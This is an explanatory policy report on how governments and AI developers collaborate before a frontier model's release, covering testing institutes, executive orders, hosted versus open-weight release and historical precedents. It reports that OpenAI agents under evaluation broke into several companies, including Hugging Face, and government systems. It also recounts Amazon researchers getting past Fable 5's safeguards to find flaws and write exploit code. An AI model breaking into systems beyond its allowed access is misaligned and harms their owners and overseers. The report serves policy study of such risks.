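# Government and AI developer collaboration before a model is released: what it requires and why there was little of it before 2022

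## What collaboration before release means

Collaboration before release is the work an AI company and a government do together before the company widely releases a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The company can tell the government what the model can do, let officials test it, discuss with them who should have it first, and give regulators and the operators of hospitals or power grids some time to prepare. A model is widely released when the general public or any paying customer can use it.

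Testing institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate AI models, do much of the work on the government's side. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These institutes test models and report the results but do not license them, and their access can depend on the goodwill of developers. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the British institute might not get to test the two companies' new models.

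A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. Fifteen US companies made such promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). President Trump obtained a different set in September 2026, when six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord had no dates. In December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

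An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It is quick to issue because it needs no vote in Congress. However, it can bind a private company only where a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, lasted from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Its successor, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

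### From training to wide release

Claude Fable 5, which the US developer Anthropic released in June 2026, illustrates most of the stages a frontier model goes through. The dates of the earliest stages are better recorded for its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview.

A model's path to release starts with training, in which computers adjust a vast set of numbers, the model's weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. Further training then shapes it into an assistant. Engineers save and test snapshots during training, so the developer has some idea of what the finished model will be able to do. Anthropic wrote in Mythos Preview's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests) that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. A government that hears of a model at this point has the most time to prepare, but it also knows the least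 about what it is preparing for.

Employees usually get the model next. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that it first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Employees can therefore be making daily use of a capability of obvious interest to a security service before the public has heard of the model. Officials who learn only of planned releases will miss this internal use, and they may also object to it. In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described an unpublished White House framework that would limit employees' access to a model during a 30-day government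 review and require detailed logs of who used it.

Safety testing overlaps with internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's own staff ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5, but outside testers received different versions, some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers can measure what the model is able to do on a version without refusals, and use the finished version to check whether the safeguards hold. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Their findings can support an objection if they arrive while the launch date can still be changed.

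Limited access comes next. A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a model before the public does, usually to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. In June it released one model in two forms with identical weights. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for vetted defenders of critical software, and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, was for everybody. Outsiders can start to prepare at this stage, and a government can influence which of them get access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, the same month at the Trump administration's request. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) relayed a report from The Information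 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

Fable 5 was widely released on 9 June. On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both forms of the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for every customer. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many weaker models could find the same flaws and adds that CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong, though Anthropic is an interested party. Anthropic also says the government's letter gave no specific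 details of the concern. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 1 July. The US government had helped to test the safeguards before launch but still intervened afterwards, on evidence from a third company.

### Hosted release and open weights

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because customers never had a copy of it. They sent requests over the internet to a model running on servers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners. With this kind of release, called hosted release, the developer can watch for abuse, change the model for all users at once or close an account. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 paper, recommends releasing a model gradually through a hosted service, starting with a few selected customers,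 because the provider can then update or shut down every instance with little disruption. Anthropic also used the interval in June to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases.

Switching a model off does not undo what people have already done with it. If someone had used Fable 5 to write a working attack on 10 June, the attack would still have worked on the 13th.

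An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional", because a company can later publish the weights of a hosted model but cannot withdraw weights it has published. People who have downloaded the model can copy it, pass it on, and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on data they choose. A screening classifier on the developer's servers offers no protection, because the downloaded model runs without it. The developer also can no longer see what users do, as the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, pointed out in its report on open weights. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, its researcher Aidan Clark explained,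 "This one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a range of release options from fully closed to fully open, including staged release. In a staged release, the developer releases a model to increasingly large groups, or releases increasingly large versions of it, and watches for problems and corrects them between stages. A company may also host a model first and publish the weights once it is satisfied, but this depends on keeping the weights secure until then. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

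Releasing a model's weights can still be worthwhile. Outsiders can audit the model, researchers can study its internals, and organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their own premises. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, add that running and altering the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so misuse of frontier models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors. They still want evaluations to trigger action at a lower level of capability when the weights will be public. Open weights also change the timing of collaboration. A government that discovers a problem in a hosted model a week after release can ask for a repair, at some cost. If the weights are public, a late discovery can help defenders protect themselves, but the release can't be undone. The UK AISI rates careful selection of training data and audits with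 full access to the model among the most important measures for open-weight models, and both take place before the weights are released.

### Lobbying, procurement and regulation

Collaboration before release concerns a particular model, or a capability that models are about to have, and what someone should test, decide or fix before the public gets it. Its subject distinguishes it from other meetings between companies and governments, which the same people often attend.

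Lobbying is an attempt to influence the rules. A draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows 30. Officials may have learned a good deal about what companies would tolerate from that dispute, but they would not have learned what any model could do.

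In procurement, an agency buys a model for its own use. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency learns about a model when it buys one, but it asks whether the product suits its own work, and the purchase gives a hospital or a bank no warning.

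Ordinary regulation sets standing rules for every company and penalties for breaking them. Its strictest form here would be preclearance, a legal rule that no model may go on sale until a public authority has approved it. By its own terms, Executive Order 14409 cannot be read to authorise such a rule. Regulation and collaboration can overlap, since a law can require developers to cooperate with testers. In June 2026, a compulsory directive led directly to two weeks of joint work on a classifier. Collaboration can also bias regulation. Anthropic has promised to provide the government with staff, computing power and help with common standards. The institute is short of these resources, and if it comes to depend on Anthropic for them, it may find it harder to rule against the company. This danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which public rules come to favour the companies they govern.

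### Five requirements

Collaboration needs five things to make a difference before release, and a gap in any one of them can make the others useless. For example, testers who find a danger just before a launch achieve little if nobody has the power to postpone it.

1. Early information. Officials have to know that a model is coming, and roughly what it may be able to do, while plans can still change. This takes a reporting trigger, an event such as a test result or a planned release that prompts the developer to call.
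2. Access for competent testers. They need the model itself, in a version that does not hide its abilities behind refusals, along with the skill and computing power to examine it.
3. Legal authority and protection. A government needs a lawful basis for what it asks or orders. A company needs to know that its secrets will stay secret, which is why Executive Order 14409 attaches conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property to the government's access.
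4. A way to decide on release. Somebody must turn findings into an answer: go ahead, wait, or release to fewer people. After the June directive Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".
5. Time for others to prepare. Lead time runs from the moment those who must prepare can act until wide release. A month of confidential review gives a water company no lead time at all if nobody tells it what to fix.

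### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- October 2016: The Obama White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- 2019: OpenAI releases the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which builds on voluntary commitments from 15 companies.
- November 2023: Britain launches its AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute.
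- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give NIST access to major new models before and after release.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive; general access to Fable 5 returns on 1 July.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the dates by which six companies are to carry out their September commitments.

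## The argument for preparing before a model is released

A government could wait until a frontier model is on sale and then deal with whatever goes wrong, as it does with most software. The case for starting earlier is an argument about timing, and it has four premises:

1. Some harms follow a release within days or weeks.
2. Institutions take much longer than that to adapt.
3. A release is hard to reverse.
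4. The developer knows of a new capability before anyone else does.

When all four conditions hold, a hospital that starts preparing on release day has started too late, and only the developer could have enabled it to start earlier. None of the conditions holds for every capability, so the argument is much stronger for some dangers than for AI in general.

### How well the premises hold

Harm comes quickly when someone who has a model needs little else to do damage with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from development to harm into stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, a first harm occurs, such as a thief getting into a company's files, and wider damage follows. A cyberattack can go through the later stages very quickly. If employers replace workers with AI, the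 damage comes through thousands of separate decisions, and it may take years to work out how much of it AI caused.

In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues thought that failures of AI safeguards had so far done relatively little harm. The evidence on cyberattacks has grown since then. Within three days of Fable 5's wide release, US officials had a report from Amazon on how to get past its safeguards, although Amazon's researchers were demonstrating a weakness, not attacking anyone. Harm can also come before release. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into several companies and some government systems, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the New York Times. The agents that broke into one of those companies, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, were being evaluated, not working for a customer.

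Institutions are often slow to respond to harm. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design rules. But slow control is often good enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes a common pattern in which regulators fail at first, millions of polluting cars reach the roads, and the rules then catch up. The article counts this as success only if the environment suffers no sudden collapse or permanent loss in the meantime. So the slowness of institutions matters most when harm is sudden or permanent. Governments can also move fast when the task is small. The June directive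 against Anthropic took a letter to one company, but repairing the software of several thousand hospitals and water companies is a much larger task.

Published weights are the clearest example of an irreversible release, but restricting access also offers less protection than it seems to. Meta gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and the weights leaked online a week later. Other developers can also reproduce a model's capabilities without its weights. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability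 has been falling about fortyfold a year. Withdrawing a hosted model therefore makes its capabilities unavailable only until another developer reproduces them.

A developer learns some of what a model can do before anyone else, as the early signs during Mythos Preview's training showed, but it doesn't learn everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how some of the company's staff, given a model built for long tasks, ran into new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. A developer also doesn't know which hospital is still running a ten-year-old operating system, while the hospital knows that but not what the next model can do. The two therefore have good reason to talk, and a warning from the developer will not be enough by itself.

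The argument for preparing before release is strongest for cyber capabilities, because attacks are quick, repairs depend on many separate owners, the skill spreads, and a developer can measure much of that skill in tests.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can control the technology but know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

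Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but too much else depended on the car to change it easily. Collingridge called this entrenchment, where technologies have grown up around each other and changing one means changing many.

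Collingridge thought that better forecasting was hopeless, so he looked for ways to keep the cost of control low. His main advice was to prefer corrigible decisions, in which people can discover mistakes quickly and correct them at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), highlight some of his less famous advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. They also note his warning that competition makes correction harder, because rivals focus on perfecting one option and stop looking at others. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

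Shortly before release, a frontier model is still at the early stage of the dilemma, when the developer can retrain it, restrict it or keep it back but does not know what millions of people will do with it. Testing is an attempt to learn some of this while the model is still easy to change. Staged release extends the time in which the decision can be corrected, while publishing the weights makes it almost impossible to reverse.

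Croy objects that Collingridge conceded too much by giving up on prediction. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to choose the more corrigible path would have been useless. Croy thinks that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and entrenchment, and that people could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) adds that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that his criteria, taken seriously, could stop people from developing new technologies at all.

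Some kinds of risk are easier to predict than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators did best when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. They struggled with broad, loosely defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention. A general-purpose model, taken as a whole, looks like one of the hard cases. Its ability to break into computers is much closer to the easy cases, because defenders already know what a software flaw is and how to fix it. Officials can prepare for that ability without forecasting everything else the model will change.

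### How much lead time helps

A small model shows how the timing works. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let P be the time that defenders need to prepare, for instance to patch their software. Let L be the lead time, which starts when they can begin. Let C be the time from that same moment until another developer releases the same capability. Then

**exposed period = max(0, P − min(L, C))**

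The capability reaches the public at L or C, whichever comes first. The exposed period is the time still needed after that to finish preparing, and it cannot be less than zero.

| Preparation needed (P) | Lead time (L) | Rival's release (C) | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 0 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 120 days | 30 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| 120 days | 90 days | 90 days | 30 days |
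| 120 days | 180 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| 80 days | 90 days | 90 days | 0 days |

If defenders need 120 days to prepare and a rival's model will be out in 90, a 30-day lead before release leaves them exposed for 90 days, while a 90-day lead reduces that to 30. Only faster preparation can reduce the exposure further, because the rival's model will be out after 90 days however long the lead is.

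The rival's date is the hardest of the three to know, and it may be very soon. If Anthropic is right that many weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, C was already zero for those flaws, and holding Fable 5 back could not have protected anyone from them. For a capability only one company has, C could be months or more. A government that works with several developers can affect C, because a delay they all accept also postpones the rival's date.

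The model leaves out a lot. It treats defenders as either ready or not, when in practice some hospitals finish preparing in a week and others never do. It gives every exposed day the same weight, although attackers may need time to learn a new tool. It also assumes P is fixed. Trusted partners who get the model early can use it to find their own flaws, which shortens P during the lead time. A wide release might shorten P too, if it prompts people who had ignored the warnings to prepare.

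### Learning from release

The last possibility is close to OpenAI's main argument against holding models back. Under its policy of iterative deployment, the company releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches what people do with them, and uses the lessons in the next one. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) applies this policy to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". It argues that a gradual transition gives the public and policymakers time to understand the technology, try it for themselves and regulate it while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very difficult to plan without real experience.

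The case for preparing before a model is released depends largely on how AI improves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two possibilities. If AI will leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, people can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it took this approach when it first withheld GPT-2. If AI improves in steps, people learn from each model how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now believes AI improves in steps. Altman defended the policy of learning through deployment again on 18 November 2026, after the break-ins by the company's agents. 凤凰网 reported that he called the break-ins learning experiences and said that facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough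 theory* observed that the policy also fits the company's commercial strategy.

This is a serious argument, and Collingridge would have recognised much of it. But it depends on the mistakes being small enough to learn from and on somebody being able to correct them. That is more plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for a model that writes working attacks.

Developers can also learn from real use without releasing a model to the whole public. The best evidence is OpenAI's experience with its long-running model. A limited group inside the company used the model and revealed failures that the tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. It concluded that developers need to pair tests with limited, monitored deployment that they can roll back.

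The developer of a hosted model learns from seeing how people use it, but a water company learns nothing until it is affected. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report aggregate statistics on how people use their models, which would share some of what developers learn. Gradual releases can also come too close together. If the same defenders need 120 days to prepare for each new capability and a new one arrives every 60 days, then even if each step is small, they fall further behind with every release.

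From the start, OpenAI attached conditions to its policy of continuous deployment. In 2023 it wrote that if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted, "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". In the same statement, it supported independent audits before release and said it was important for major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. OpenAI later added that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

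OpenAI's recent positions go further. *Pacing our model development* says the company has kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while smaller-scale work continues. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. OpenAI, the leading advocate of learning by release, therefore accepts much of the case for early information and testing. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much anyone can learn before the public has the model, and how long the public should wait.

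### What waiting costs

Delay has drawbacks even when it works, because restricting a capability usually blocks good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing virology from a model's knowledge, which might hinder a terrorist but would also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. The conflict is sharper in cybersecurity, because the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets the owner find it first. A delay that keeps the model from defenders as well could leave them worse off.

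The lead-time model can account for the benefits that users lose by waiting. If the extra lead comes entirely from holding the model back, each further day of waiting removes one exposed day until L reaches P or C. Until then, another day of waiting is worthwhile if the expected harm of an exposed day is greater than the benefit users lose by waiting a day. In the worked example, when the lead goes from 30 to 90 days, users lose 60 days of benefits and 60 days of exposure are removed. When it goes from 90 to 180 days, users lose another 90 days of benefits with no further reduction in exposure.

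People will not weigh the benefits and harms of a release evenly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everybody. Customers know they are waiting for a model, but the future victims of an attack don't yet know that they will be victims.

A second problem is that early rules may address the wrong danger. Officials who regulate a model before anyone has experience with it have to guess at its dangers, and they may still be enforcing those rules when a different danger arises. Strict controls also take a lot of effort to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy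 and even military confrontation. Those enforcing nuclear controls could at least monitor a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

These objections apply more to some kinds of preparation than others. By Collingridge's test, the safest early measures are those that are easy to undo. If a government tests a model and finds nothing, it has lost some staff time. A hospital's backup generator is useful whether an AI-assisted attack or a storm cuts the power. A permanent licensing law is much harder to undo, so lawmakers need better evidence about what the danger is before passing one.

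### Societal adaptation and adaptation buffers

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They describe three kinds of measures. Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example through better detection and prosecution of attackers. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. Defence against an attack on a power grid would include using AI to find and patch flaws, and remedy would include drills for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. They also want early reports of large training runs and test results, which would help planners prepare for the right attacks.

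In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, but the capability has not yet spread widely. Toner rejects the idea of permanently containing dangerous capabilities. Governments can track the enormous computing clusters that the most advanced models need, but a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper and often runs on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

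Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner. The lead-time model shows why forecasting is valuable. In the case with a 30-day lead and 90 days of exposure, if defenders learn what is coming 60 days earlier, L rises to 90 days and C to 150, because both clocks start sooner. Exposure falls to 30 days without any customer waiting longer. Holding the release for another 30 days would then remove the remaining exposure. Delay alone could not have removed all of it, because the rival's release would have come first. Forecasting helps in this way only if the forecast is specific enough to act on, so Croy's point about partial prediction applies here too.

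Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. Several threats might arrive at once, someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or operators of critical infrastructure might be unable to adapt in time. Toner is also much less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because humans have long experience with people misusing tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

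The weakest part of the case is the evidence that preparation works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning the response to AI-assisted cyberattacks, but finds current efforts "uneven and largely untested". According to the report, it is also uncertain whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. Researchers have started to work on measurement. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with and adapt to advanced AI, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends them to what individual companies contribute, with one illustrative case study. Until such work produces tested figures, P is largely a guess, and a government that asks a developer for 30 or 90 days cannot say with much confidence what defenders will finish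 in that time.

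## What earlier technologies show

Officials and inventors have had to prepare for other technologies before they reached the public. The six cases here run from a pause in genetic research in 1974 to the launch of 5G telephone networks in 2022. For each, it helps to ask who understood the technology, what the state could require, how much time there was, what people did and what resulted.

| Case | Who had the knowledge | What the state could require | Time available | What people did | Result |
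|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | A small community of biologists | Conditions on research grants | About two years, with the riskiest work on hold | Paused, met, and matched precautions to hazards | Guidelines in 1976, loosened later |
| Cryptography papers, from about 1980 | University researchers and the National Security Agency | Secrecy orders and export controls, both contested | As long as a journal took to review a paper | Authors sent papers to the agency by choice | Few objections, but a disputed paper spread anyway |
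| Nanomaterials, 2006–2009 | Manufacturers | Reporting and testing, under powers the US held in reserve | None for products already on sale | Governments asked for data | 11 British submissions, 29 American submitters, little safety data |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–2018 | Google, the chipmakers and some customers | No early notice | Seven months | Companies prepared repairs in secret | Many defenders surprised, some repairs faulty |
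| 5G and aircraft altimeters, 2020–2022 | Aviation and telecoms engineers, who disagreed | Almost anything, but through separate agencies | Over five years from the first warning to the auction | The government sold the frequencies first | Delays, disruption and refitted aircraft |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Companies, which shared data with regulators | Authorisation before general use | 11 months | Regulators advised early and factories started early | Effective vaccines, with doses ready |

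### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from two different sources. When the technique arrived in 1973, biologists worried that altered bacteria might carry cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes out of the laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how a single experiment both raised these fears and encouraged entrepreneurs.

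The scientists working on recombinant DNA understood its dangers best, and they acted first. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg led a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, a conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draft guidelines. All three happened. Many scientists protested after the committee's letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. No law required the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

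In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They had to make rules for experiments whose risks nobody had measured, and measuring the risks required doing some of the experiments. They decided to match the precautions to the suspected hazard. Physical containment used sealed cabinets and controlled air flow to keep organisms in, and biological containment used weakened strains that would die outside the laboratory. The participants ruled out a few experiments for the time being and agreed, though not unanimously, that the rest could go ahead. The meeting led to the NIH guidelines of 1976 (Embryo Project Encyclopedia).

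The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, written 25 years later, called the scientists' response remarkably swift. Two years from letter to guidelines would be slow for an AI release, but the pause held back the most worrying experiments in the meantime. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke the guidelines. It had no such power over private companies, though many followed the guidelines voluntarily. From the late 1970s, the NIH loosened the guidelines as researchers gained experience.

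Biologists across the field stopped this research, agreed on precautions and started again under rules they could relax, which is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. This is better evidence of success than the absence of any known epidemic from the research, which proves little about the guidelines because the danger may have been much smaller than biologists feared in 1974.

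### Cryptography papers

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, dominated US expertise in cryptography, the science of codes. Then university researchers began to publish powerful methods of their own. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break.

The first attempts to control encryption research went badly. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a 1977 letter warning an engineering society that it might be prosecuted under export law if researchers presented certain papers at its symposium. The writer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA, whose director later denied any attempt to suppress research. The symposium went ahead. The following year, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer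 scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office withdrew the order after public protests. According to The Encryption Compendium, an online guide to writing about encryption, the NSA also sought a law to limit publication but did not get one.

In 1980 a nine-member study group, which included academics and the NSA's general counsel, looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed instead that authors send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's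 science adviser. The author would still be free to publish after that review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It raised security concerns about two and settled both with the authors. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports an NSA spokeswoman's figure of about 93% for approvals, but Davida told Markoff that the agency had "bullied the academic community". *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) found the scheme still running, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. The figures cover only papers that authors chose to submit, so they don't show whether other researchers avoided the subject or the agency.

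The voluntary scheme also had a threat behind it. In early 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, a former NSA director who had moved to the CIA, twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it themselves, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). The government also had power over research it funded. The National Science Foundation attached a condition to one cryptography grant that let officials hold back possibly secret results for up to 60 days while they reviewed them.

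The NSA worried most about papers containing a breakthrough, which it called "blockbuster" papers. The journal and the agency reviewed papers at the same time, so other people could have a breakthrough before any official had read it. A dispute in 1989 showed how easily a paper could spread. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, though the agency said it had no record of a review. Merkle had already sent the paper to colleagues for comment. One of them passed it to John Gilmore, a consultant who opposed the restriction and sent the paper to more than 8,000 computer sites.

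Wallerstein warned against assuming the scheme would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year and mostly knew each other. The NSA had expertise in the subject, and few papers caused it trouble.

### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have features roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across, and at that size a familiar chemical can behave differently than usual. By the mid-2000s companies were selling products that contained nanomaterials, but governments knew very little about the risks. Britain's environment ministry, Defra (2006), acknowledged that it had very little evidence, which made it difficult to tell how far existing rules covered these materials.

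From September 2006 to September 2008, Defra invited companies and universities to voluntarily submit what they knew. The minister responsible, Lord Rooker, said it was critical that as many organisations as possible take part, and the industry's trade body welcomed the scheme (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). Defra had received six submissions by April 2007 and believed that more were on the way (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). A year later it had nine, none of them from the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). By its seventh quarterly report, it had received eleven, nine from industry and two from academia.

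The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a bigger effort. It held a first public meeting in June 2005, consulted until it launched its scheme in January 2008, and wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 companies. By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had sent in information on 123 materials, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies had agreed to help produce new test data. Most submitters described a material and its uses, but very few included a study of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment.

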